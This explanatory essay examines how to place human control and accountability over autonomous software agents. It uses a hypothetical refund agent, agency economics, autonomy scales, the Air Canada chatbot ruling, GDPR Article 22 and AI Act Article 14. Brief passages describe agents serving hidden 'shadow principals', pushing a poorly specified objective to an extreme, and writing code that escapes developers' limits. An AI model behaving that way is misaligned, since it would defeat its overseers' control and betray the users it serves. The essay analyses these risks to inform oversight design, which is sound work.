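# Where to place human control when software acts on its own: autonomy and accountability for outcomes

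## Autonomy, control and accountability: the basic ideas

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself. Businesses use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, change production systems and buy things, often without anyone reviewing an action beforehand. People and organisations are still accountable for the results. Much of the debate is therefore about where to place human control: in approving each action, monitoring the work as it happens, setting limits in advance, or imposing legal consequences afterwards.

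A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads 1,000 requests a day, compares each with the order records and the refund policy, and pays or declines it. On a typical day it makes 20 errors, which cost $5,950 in total. Nineteen of them cost $50 each, and one costs $5,000 (for example, a refund for a bulk order that the buyer never sent back).

A human review costs $2 per request, so reviewing everything costs $2,000 a day. That looks like a bargain against $5,950, but it depends heavily on which errors the reviewer catches. The large one makes up 84% of the loss. A reviewer who stops all nineteen small errors and misses the large one has saved the company $950 at a cost of $2,000. A reviewer who catches only the large one leaves the company $3,000 better off. (Economists would count both the reviewer's pay and the losses that slip through as agency costs,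 the price of having someone else act for you.)

Real products work much like this. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes agents in Amazon's customer-service software that can look up an order and process a refund without a human. A year later Amazon added a feature that keeps the agent on a case from start to finish. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* that the agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates the return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the refund exceeds limits the company has set or the case needs human judgement.

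Suppose the $5,000 has gone out and the retailer's finance director wants to know who answers for it. There are at least four candidates. The overseer, the person assigned to approve, watch or correct the agent, had this refund on a screen along with hundreds of others. The manager approved the agent based on an error rate of 2%, which was accurate. The deployer, the company that put the agent to work, wrote the refund policy but not the software. The developer built the software but has never seen this retailer's customers. Each has some reason to blame one of the others. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the worry that nobody may end up responsible.

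Current practice does not settle who is accountable for what an AI agent does. Users of Grok Bot, an assistant that phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, are legally responsible for its calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the legal question "wide open" when consumers are harmed.

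### What autonomy is

The retailer is the principal here, the party on whose behalf someone does the task. Whoever receives the task, human or software, is the delegate. Economists call every delegate an "agent", which can cause confusion with software agents.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a software agent as a system that contains at least one AI model, operates in some environment and takes actions within it. The paper distinguishes agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and an agent's tools limit its agency. Autonomy is the extent to which the developers designed the agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping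 to ask for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

The retailer can limit the agent's abilities and its autonomy separately. Removing the agent's access to the payment system reduces what it can do. Requiring a clerk's signature leaves its abilities unchanged but reduces its autonomy, which for any delegate is the range of decisions it may take without asking.

Feng and colleagues sort autonomy into five levels according to the role the user plays. Their own example holds the agent and the request fixed (a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States) and varies only the user's part. At Level 1 the agent suggests search queries while the user does the research. At Level 5 the agent delivers a finished report. Applied to refunds, the levels look like this:

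| Level | User's role | What the refund agent does | What control the clerk keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Looks up an order or drafts a reply when the clerk asks | Runs the case and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Works on some steps while the clerk works on others | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and runs the case, asking the clerk for advice along the way | Can comment, request changes or pause the work, but may have no way to take it over |
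| 4 | Approver | Runs the case alone and stops only when it is stuck or the action is consequential | Says yes or no, and may choose beforehand which actions need a yes |
| 5 | Observer | Runs every case alone and works around obstacles | Can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. For a refund agent, that is the customer, and the retailer would not want the customer to approve the payment. The levels therefore apply to a refund agent only if the retailer's own staff are treated as the user. Amazon's agent is then at about Level 4, and the hypothetical agent is at Level 5 if nobody reviews its work.

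Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels for rating companies' in-house agents, traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines, and to the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. Feng and colleagues add that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, includes one scale that combines the two, starting with a system that can do a single automated task and ending with one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. This difference affects whether fully autonomous agents can be said to exist. The survey repeats the view that none are yet in operation, while Feng and colleagues already place two systems at Level 5: Voyager, which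 plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which runs experiments and writes papers. Their Level 5 requires only that nobody else takes part, so an agent can qualify without being good at everything.

The design view seems more useful for a retailer with a refund queue because the retailer can act on it. The retailer can still require the software to ask a person for approval, however good the software becomes.

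A level of autonomy is a poor measure of risk by itself, though. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue on its own with one that needs a user's simple approval first, and conclude that the risks are similar. They also list two unsolved problems at Level 4. Users who lose interest may approve actions without thinking, and an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. A dollar threshold that catches the $5,000 refund would miss fifty separate $100 refunds to the same fraudster.

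### What accountability is

The definition that fits the finance director's question comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted to determine whether European Union officials were accountable, but found that the word had become a loose label for good intentions. He narrowed it to a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

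Two details of the definition matter for software. First, consequences need only be possible. They may be fines, dismissal or a ruined reputation, but if none are possible, Bovens thinks the actor is merely supplying information. Second, openness is not enough. A complete log of every refund on a shared drive makes nobody accountable until a particular person has to explain it to someone who can judge the explanation. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a praiseworthy quality that organisations like to claim. A retailer can claim that virtue without having a forum to answer to.

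The actor has to be a person or an organisation, not the software agent. The agent can produce text that explains a refund, and that text may be useful evidence, but a program cannot be punished by a fine or a dismissal. If the company retrains the agent or switches it off, that is a repair rather than a punishment, and the company pays for it.

Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports that Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and that the airline's chatbot suggested passengers could apply for a bereavement fare after the purchase. Employees later said passengers could not do this. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for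 its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

That case has all of Bovens's elements: an actor, a forum, a bad justification, a judgement and a consequence. But apparently neither side offered evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it, so the passenger won without anyone establishing why the chatbot had been wrong. Bovens recognises that a forum might settle for this because holding the organisation as a whole to account spares the forum the work of finding out which official did what. He thinks it is fairer to judge each person by their own contribution, but this requires someone to do that work.

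### Four things that usually go together

In a one-person shop, accountability, control, liability and moral responsibility all fall on the owner, and there is little reason to distinguish them. In a larger business they can come apart completely. Suppose that four different parties have some connection with the $5,000 refund:

- A technician at the company that hosts the retailer's servers could have shut the agent down at any moment. Nobody had told the technician that refunds were going wrong, or made it part of the job to check. The technician had control and nothing else.
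- A contractor who tested the agent months earlier noticed that it misread bulk orders, and kept quiet in order to finish early. The contract is over, it ruled out later claims, and the contractor no longer has access to the system or any duty to explain. What remains is moral responsibility.
- An insurer sold the retailer a policy against mistaken refunds and now has to pay. It did nothing wrong, could not have stopped the refund, and need not justify anyone's conduct. It has liability, the legal duty to pay for or repair harm.
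- The new head of customer service started the morning after the refund. The board expects her to explain what happened and may cut her bonus if the explanation is poor. She is accountable, though she had no control over the agent when it paid, is not to blame, and does not owe the $5,000.

Liability is usually a form of accountability, because a court hears reasons before it orders anyone to pay. An insurer is an exception, because it has to pay without having to give an explanation.

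Control and accountability are easy to confuse. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, since control also includes orders, financial incentives and rules set beforehand. A $500 cap in the payment system, for example, controls the agent without requiring anyone to justify anything. Accountability in his sense comes after the fact, but people who expect to face questions tend to adjust what they do in advance. A manager may therefore set up an agent differently today because they expect to be judged on the results next month.

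### Where control can sit

The $5,000 refund passes several points at which a person could have made a difference.

The retailer can set advance limits (permissions, caps and prohibitions) before the agent starts work. A $500 payment cap would prevent the large error, but the nineteen $50 errors would still go through.

The retailer can require a person to approve a refund before it is paid. Approving all 1,000 requests costs $2,000 a day and makes every customer wait. If ten requests a day exceed $500, approving only those costs $20 a day. A second program can also replace the human approver and allow or block each payment. Whoever writes this automated check has to decide beforehand what it should block.

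While the agent works through the queue, an overseer can supervise it and step in when something looks wrong. An overseer who sees refunds double within an hour can halt the agent and limit the damage. A single payment is harder to stop because it may be complete before anyone reacts.

Afterwards, the retailer can audit the day's refunds, try to recover the money and correct the policy, and a court or regulator can decide who pays. These steps can't stop the $5,000 from being paid out, and they depend on records that someone had to set up earlier. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (the consumer-protection agency), said in September 2026 that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, takes this to mean that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced.

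The five levels cover only part of this timeline. They describe how involved the user is while the work is going on, but not the size of the cap or who pays. A Level 5 agent that cannot refund more than $50 may well be safer than a Level 4 agent with no cap and an inattentive approver.

Nothing prevents a company from using several of these controls together, and Amazon's product already combines a limit with a human decision above it. People disagree about which control should carry most of the weight, and there are four main positions:

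- A person should approve each consequential action before the software carries it out.
- A person should supervise the software while it works and step in when needed.
- People should set limits in advance and let software enforce them.
- Whoever deploys the software should answer for the outcome, whichever controls they chose.

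## What the economics of delegation says

Each of the four positions is a proposal for controlling a delegate. Economists have worked on that problem since the 1970s, mostly with employees and company managers in mind. Their models help to identify the drawbacks of a control and when its benefits outweigh them. Some of the results depend on the delegate having a wage to lose, so applying them to software requires care.

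### What it costs to rely on someone else

Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the basic account in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective, Jensen's central idea was that people pursue their own objectives, and that the resulting conflicts impose costs which organisations have to manage. For example, a manager who owns her whole company bears the full cost of a $10,000 office carpet. If she sells 40% of the shares, the carpet costs her $6,000 and the new shareholders pay the rest, so she is more likely to buy it.

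The shareholders can pay an auditor to watch the manager. She can also reassure them at her own expense, for example by buying a bond that compensates them if she misbehaves. Some waste will still occur. TheoryHub's *Agency costs* defines agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the delegate's spending on bonding, and the residual loss caused by their diverging interests.

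The principal wants to minimise the total cost, not just the number of errors, so a reviewer who stops nineteen of the refund agent's twenty daily errors can still leave the retailer worse off. Bonding is harder to arrange because the software has nothing to pledge, but the company that sells it can offer a guarantee.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models a delegate who chooses how hard to work and a principal who can judge the delegate only by the result, which also depends on luck. The delegate can slack off because nobody observes the effort, a problem economists call moral hazard. Paying by results gives the delegate a reason to work, but it also makes the delegate's pay depend partly on luck, and most people will accept lower average pay to avoid that.

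In Holmstrom's worked example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a flat 1/4 on condition that he put in an effort of 1. If she can see only how long the machine runs, the best contract pays 1/16 if it fails at once and more the longer it runs. The repairman then puts in half as much effort, and Holmstrom's measure of their joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

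Any further information about the effort, even if imperfect, can recover part of that loss if it adds to what can be inferred from the result alone. For example, the manager of a clerk who approves refunds could use the time the clerk spends reading each order. The manager could also use news of increased fraud at other retailers. The clerk has no influence over that fraud, but knowing about it helps the manager tell whether this month's losses come from carelessness or bad luck.

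That model gives the delegate only one job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the delegate several tasks, so that rewarding one draws effort away from the others. For example, a clerk paid a bonus for each refund request closed may close many requests but take less care in deciding them. Their main illustration is the proposal to pay teachers according to test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who passed test answers to her geography classes in 1989 to improve her own rating. When an important part of a job is very hard to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage, with no bonus even for the parts that are easy to measure.

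Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that constraints can substitute for rewards. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run some errands during working hours, because the commission pulls the salesperson back to work. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage needs stricter rules. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his career as a move from models of pay towards models in which firms rely heavily on non-financial instruments. This is an economic argument for advance limits, and it applies best where good work is hard to measure. The 1991 model also recommends making each task the responsibility of one person. (If several people produce a result together, it may reveal little about any one of them, which economists call moral hazard in teams.)

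### When the delegate knows more

Principals often delegate because the delegate knows something they do not. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) weighs the benefit of that knowledge against the drawback of the delegate's different aims.

Suppose the right refund for a damaged item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% of the price, depending on photographs that only the clerk has seen. The loss from a wrong decision is the square of the error, measured as a fraction of the price, so missing by 20 percentage points is four times as bad as missing by 10. A manager who has not seen the photographs does best to refund half the price every time. Her average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, which is the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

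The clerk knows the right figure but likes happy customers, and always adds a bias b, even if that means paying more than the full price. Delegating to the clerk therefore produces a loss of b². The manager should delegate as long as b² is smaller than 1/12, the loss from deciding without knowing the right figure. That means accepting a bias of up to about 0.29, or 29% of the full price. A clerk who overpays by 10% of the full price produces a loss of 0.01, about an eighth of the loss if the manager decides herself.

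The manager could instead ask the clerk for a report and decide for herself. But the clerk has a reason to exaggerate and the manager knows it, so she can believe only vague reports. If the clerk can credibly report just "low" or "high", the average loss is 1/48 + b², always more than the b² from delegating. Finer reports become possible as the bias shrinks, but the average loss stays above b². Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the two sides' aims are extremely far apart. This suggests that adding an approval step can make outcomes worse, though the model assumes a perfectly informed delegate, and real delegates are not perfectly informed.

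A limit set in advance works better than full delegation. With a bias of 0.2, full delegation produces an average loss of 0.04, and capping refunds at 80% of the price reduces it to about 0.029. Some customers with badly damaged items now get too little, but this underpayment is smaller than the overpayment the cap prevents. The manager can set the cap without looking at any photographs, as long as she has a fair idea of the clerk's bias.

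### Formal and real authority

A manager can keep the right to decide and still have little influence over what happens. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which of several projects are good. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If she learns nothing and the subordinate recommends a project, she has the right to refuse it, but she accepts because a project picked at random could be a disaster and the recommended one is probably decent.

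A human sign-off on the refund agent can easily end up like this, even if the overseer is diligent and doesn't trust computers too much. One overseer working eight hours on 1,000 requests has about 29 seconds for each. If she manages to examine 100 properly, she has formal authority over all 1,000 refunds but real authority over only those 100. Given what she knows, it would be foolish to refuse any of the other 900, because the agent is right 98% of the time. If she chose her 100 at random, there is a 90% chance that she approved the $5,000 mistake unread.

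Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations as different as financial mutuals and nonprofits control agency problems by having some people initiate and implement decisions and others ratify and monitor them. A retailer that requires sign-off on refunds does the same, since the agent proposes and pays each refund and the overseer ratifies it. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that this formal separation can achieve very little if the person ratifying has no time to learn about the decisions.

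In the model, the more the boss investigates, the more often she overrules the subordinate, and the less reason the subordinate has to investigate. The boss may therefore do better to hand over formal authority as well.

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans apply the idea to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, a principal chooses whether a person or an AI system makes the final decision. The AI system's choices may be closer to what the principal wants, but a person who expects the system to decide has little reason to study the case. If the principal needs the person to study it, it can be better to let the person decide, and even to invest less in the system's reliability so that the person's effort still matters. This result is theoretical, and it would be a poor reason for a retailer to buy unreliable software.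 But it does identify a real problem with approval jobs, which is that people have little reason to read carefully when doing so almost never changes the outcome.

### Which results still hold for software

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that software agents cause familiar agency problems that the usual remedies do not easily fix. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the customers or the marketing, so the agent has to use discretion, as a human delegate would. The user may not be able to tell whether it did the job well or honestly. The agent may also create other agents, which the user will probably know even less about.

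The first remedy, designing incentives, fails because a bonus doesn't motivate a program. Kolt adds that software often fails through incompetence, whereas incentives address motivation. An agent may, for example, misread a bulk order without having any motive to do so. A developer could perhaps build a program to seek money for itself, but that would create the conflict of interest that incentives are supposed to fix.

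Software that acts on its own is hard to monitor because it works quickly, at large scale and in ways people do not anticipate. A principal who delegates for lack of skill will also struggle to judge the work. A second AI system can keep up with the first, but it has similar weaknesses, and people may check less carefully because it is there. Enforcement is weak too, because fines and disgrace do not deter a program, and switching it off can be expensive once a business depends on it.

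Kolt seems right about incentives and enforcement, at least for the software itself, but the case against monitoring is weaker. A retailer can test its agent on 10,000 old refund requests before it deals with customers, change one detail in a request and run it again, and record every step. A human clerk would not tolerate this much scrutiny. But such tests work best on common errors, and the old requests will not include new kinds of fraud. A complete record also may not explain why the agent made a mistake.

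Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a delegate who is neutral towards risk. The result requires the delegate to take over the gains and losses, like a franchisee who pays a fixed fee and keeps whatever is left. Software cannot take over a loss, so the result gives no reason to stop monitoring it, even though software is not averse to risk.

The part of Holmstrom's 1979 result about pay does not apply to a software agent that handles refunds, because the problem in his model arises from the delegate's dislike of effort, which the software lacks. The part about information still applies, because a retailer has to decide whether to retrain the agent, restrict it or replace it, and signals beyond the day's losses improve those decisions even though the agent isn't paid.

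The 1991 result about measurement carries over particularly well to software. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the problem it describes can arise even without a dislike of risk, when the principal cannot observe the benefit well enough to reward it. Developers, too, have to train software towards something they can measure. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that an AI system will often push to an extreme whatever its designers forgot to mention. If a developer trained a refund agent only to close requests quickly and please customers, the agent might learn to pay nearly everybody.

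Dessein's trade-off requires the agent to be biased but not to be paid, so it can apply to software, which can acquire a bias from other people. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an agent may serve without its user knowing. For example, a purchasing agent might favour suppliers who pay the platform.

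The same formula can account for incompetence. If the delegate's decisions vary randomly around their target with variance v, the expected loss from delegation is b² + v. An agent with no bias and a typical error of 30 percentage points produces a loss of 0.09, slightly worse than the ignorant manager's 0.083. A retailer can therefore compare an unbiased but error-prone agent with a skilled but biased one, and both with doing the job itself.

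Software can hold real authority without formal authority as easily as a person can, because this requires only a difference in information. Overruling a software agent does not reduce its initiative, but the clerk who works beside it may stop reading. Incentives therefore still matter for the people around the software, which is one reason Kolt turns to liability.

### The overseer is a delegate too

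The economics of delegation applies fully to an overseer, because she has a wage, limited time and something to lose. The retailer cannot easily see how carefully she reads. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) work out what a rational person does in roughly this position.

In the model, a worker chooses how often to delegate a task to an AI system, from never (0) to always (1), and how much effort to put into checking its output, also from 0 to 1. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. Workers differ in how efficiently they can do the task themselves (execution efficiency) and in how many of the system's errors they catch with a given effort (verification ability).

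In the default example, the worker succeeds at the task 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution that employs the worker gains 14 or loses 12. Doing the task by hand costs the worker 5 × (1 − efficiency), which is 2.5 at an efficiency of 0.5. Using the system is free, and a full check costs 1. The institution bears 30% of the worker's effort costs.

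At that efficiency, doing the task by hand gives the worker 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. Delegating without any check gives 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so the worker delegates. This reduces the value of the work to the institution from 6.75 to 4.9. Delegating lowers the worker's expected payoff from the outcome by 1.4 but saves 2.5 in effort, while the institution's expected payoff falls by 2.6 and it saves only 0.75.

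A worker with a verification ability below about 0.18 would not check the system's work. Catching an error is worth 8 to the worker, because redoing the task gives a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, a swing of 14, but takes 2.5 from the worker's payoff. The system makes an error 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 2.8 per task. In the model, the share of errors caught is 1 − 1/(1 + 2 × ability × effort). The first bit of effort therefore gains the worker 5.6 × ability for every 1 it takes away, so checking is worthwhile only if 5.6 × ability is greater than 1. The institution would want checking to begin at an ability of about 0.02, because it has more to lose from errors and bears little of the effort.

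The formulas give these results at an efficiency of 0.5:

| What the worker does | Share of AI errors caught | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | – | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking (ability below 0.18) | 0% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, ability 0.2 | 6% | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Delegates and checks, ability 0.37 | 31% | 3.4 | 6.7 |
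| Delegates and checks, ability 1 | 58% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker whose ability lies between 0.18 and about 0.37 does check, but the institution still gets less than it did before it had the AI system. An auditor who asked only whether checks took place would miss this loss. The system is well worth having when the worker is good at checking.

Checking begins gradually at 0.18, but delegation can change abruptly. For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes by the same amount with each additional task delegated. The worker therefore does best to delegate every task if that change is positive and none if it is negative. For someone who can hardly check at all, delegating switches from lowering the payoff to raising it as execution efficiency falls below 0.72. A worker at 0.73 does every task by hand, while one with almost the same skill at 0.71 delegates every task unchecked.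 With that switch, the institution's value drops from about 7.1 to 4.9.

Real people presumably switch less abruptly. Huang and colleagues also added a cost that rises with the square of the share delegated. In their example, this spreads the switch over efficiencies from 0.72 down to 0.68, which is still a narrow range.

Improvements can lower the institution's value near these thresholds. Suppose the institution buys a system that succeeds 70% of the time instead of 65%. A worker who checks poorly and has an efficiency of 0.8 switches from working by hand to delegating everything, and the institution's value falls from 7.2 to 6.2. Better checking can also lower the value. At an efficiency of 0.75, a worker whose verification ability rises past 0.25 switches from working by hand to delegating with a partial check, and the value falls from 7.1 to 6.2.

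Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the thresholds visible, not to estimate values for any real workplace. They also show how to fit the model to data, using a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI assistance, but took about a third less time with the AI. The AI alone matched them in 36.8% of cases. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. These results come from one person and are presented as an illustration. The model also assumes that all failures are equally serious, which is badly wrong for refunds, and that workers know how reliable the system is. Workers who overestimate its reliability delegate even more.

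An employer can respond by raising the worker's stakes. In this example, success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure, and that difference would have to exceed 25 before working by hand beat unchecked delegation at an efficiency of 0.5. The employer can also reward checking directly. A payment of 0.2 for a full check, and proportionally less for a partial one, lowers the ability at which checking starts from about 0.18 to 0.14. But the employer then has to observe the effort, which brings back Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem. A retailer can measure how long a clerk keeps an order open much more easily than how carefully the clerk reads it.

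## The position that a person should approve each consequential action

An employer can hardly observe how carefully an approver checks each action, and the models of delegation give reason to expect that approvers will often read too little. Supporters still want the approval step because it is usually the last chance to prevent a loss with little effort. If the retailer pays $5,000 to a customer who kept the goods, it may never recover the money, whereas a clerk could have refused the payment after a minute's review.

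They also have reasons that don't depend on cost. If an agent signs a contract or deletes a customer database, the owners of the company can reasonably expect that somebody entitled to agree to it did agree. An approver can hear objections, too. A customer whose refund the agent wants to decline may know something that is in no record, such as that the courier left the parcel with the wrong neighbour, and a person can recognise that whoever wrote the policy never thought of this. Finally, approval makes a decision traceable. The finance director can find out who agreed to the $5,000 refund and ask her why, which gives Bovens's forum an actor to question. (It is a separate dispute whether this makes approvers more careful or merely gives the company someone to blame.)

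Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing an agent before using it, even thoroughly, is not enough. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions beforehand, and testing long sequences costs more than most companies can afford. Checking the finished output also misses errors. The paper concludes that people must judge an agent's actions while it runs.

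### The case against full autonomy

A stricter view comes from two of the same researchers. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people rise as users give up control, and that developers should stop short of the last step. Their scale has five levels, like the one by Feng and colleagues, but it measures what the program controls and not what the user does. A refund system would climb it roughly like this:

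1. The model drafts a reply, and the rest of the program runs the same way whatever the draft contains.
2. The model picks one of two paths, "pay" or "decline".
3. The model fills in the details of a payment, such as the amount.
4. The model decides which of the available tools to use, in what order, and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it, for example a script that pays a whole batch of refunds at once.

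The paper examines how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some may benefit, since a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and, if it is accurate, save more time. But privacy, safety and security get steadily worse. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can get around such limits in ways that nobody foresaw. Mistakes also compound, because steps that are harmless separately can do damage together, and people tend to trust a usually accurate system even when it is wrong.

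Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of human control with a false alarm from around 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Supporters of full autonomy reply that highly capable AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if such a system is built, people should still keep some control over it.

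That argument supports a weaker rule than approving every action. It allows for "semi-autonomous" systems in which a person can refuse when the system goes badly wrong. It also draws on a review of products and earlier research, and doesn't measure how quickly risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next, so a retailer can't use it to work out what a given amount of control is worth.

The definition of full autonomy is also inconsistent. The text defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the scale's top level mentions only creating and running new code, which ordinary coding agents do routinely. An agent that writes and runs code inside a sealed test environment would therefore be fully autonomous according to the scale but not according to the text. The text's definition seems better, since the danger described comes from code that escapes the developers'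 limits.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law has required human involvement in some automated decisions for years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The effect of being refused a $50 refund is probably too small to qualify.

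A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This human review can happen after the software has decided, so it protects someone who was refused a loan but does not stop a mistaken payment from going out.

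An obvious way around Article 22 is to let software decide and have somebody else formally take the decision. The leading ruling on this is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, "OQ" in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

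The CJEU disagreed about who had decided, holding that when a lender draws strongly on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU also held that Article 22 prohibits such automated decisions unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains.

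The ruling doesn't specify how much a person must do for a review to count. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the result depended on the finding about how banks used the scores, and questions whether a score would obviously be a decision without that finding. The result might well be different for a lender that often departed from the scores.

How often reviewers agree with the software is an imperfect test of whether they are reviewing, though. The refund agent is right 98% of the time, so out of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 980 and a reviewer who never read anything would agree in all 1,000. The two differ only in the 20 cases the agent got wrong, so a court or auditor who wants to know whether the human review is real would do better to look at what happened to those errors.

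The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise among member states that appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. The existing article applies until those negotiations finish.

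### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses human control through the design of the system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring and credit scoring and some used in medicine and education. It probably wouldn't cover a refund agent. The table lists the clauses as they appear in the European Commission's *Article 14*, with hypothetical examples. The Act's "provider" is roughly the developer.

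| Clause | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | A credit-scoring system lets loan officers see and question each score |
| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Officers look out for unfair refusals, and for colleagues who use the scores to screen job applicants |
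| 3 | Oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The developer builds the measures in, specifies measures for the deployer to take, or does both | The developer supplies a review screen and the lender trains its officers |
| 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to spot anomalies | An officer knows that scores are poor for people with short credit histories, and notices a sudden jump in refusals |
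| 4(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong | Training includes cases in which the score was badly wrong |
| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly | An officer reads a score as a probability, not a verdict |
| 4(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | An officer grants a loan despite a low score |
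| 4(e) | They must be able to intervene, or stop the system safely | An officer halts scoring after a faulty data update |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it | Two guards each compare the face with the photograph before anyone turns a visitor away from a stadium |

Only the fifth clause requires a person to approve an action before it happens. The others give overseers the knowledge and power to reject or stop an action, which a company can provide through either approval or supervision. They also require the developer to make good oversight possible, but they don't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether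 oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the stop button exists, but it would take a trial to find out whether anyone presses it in time.

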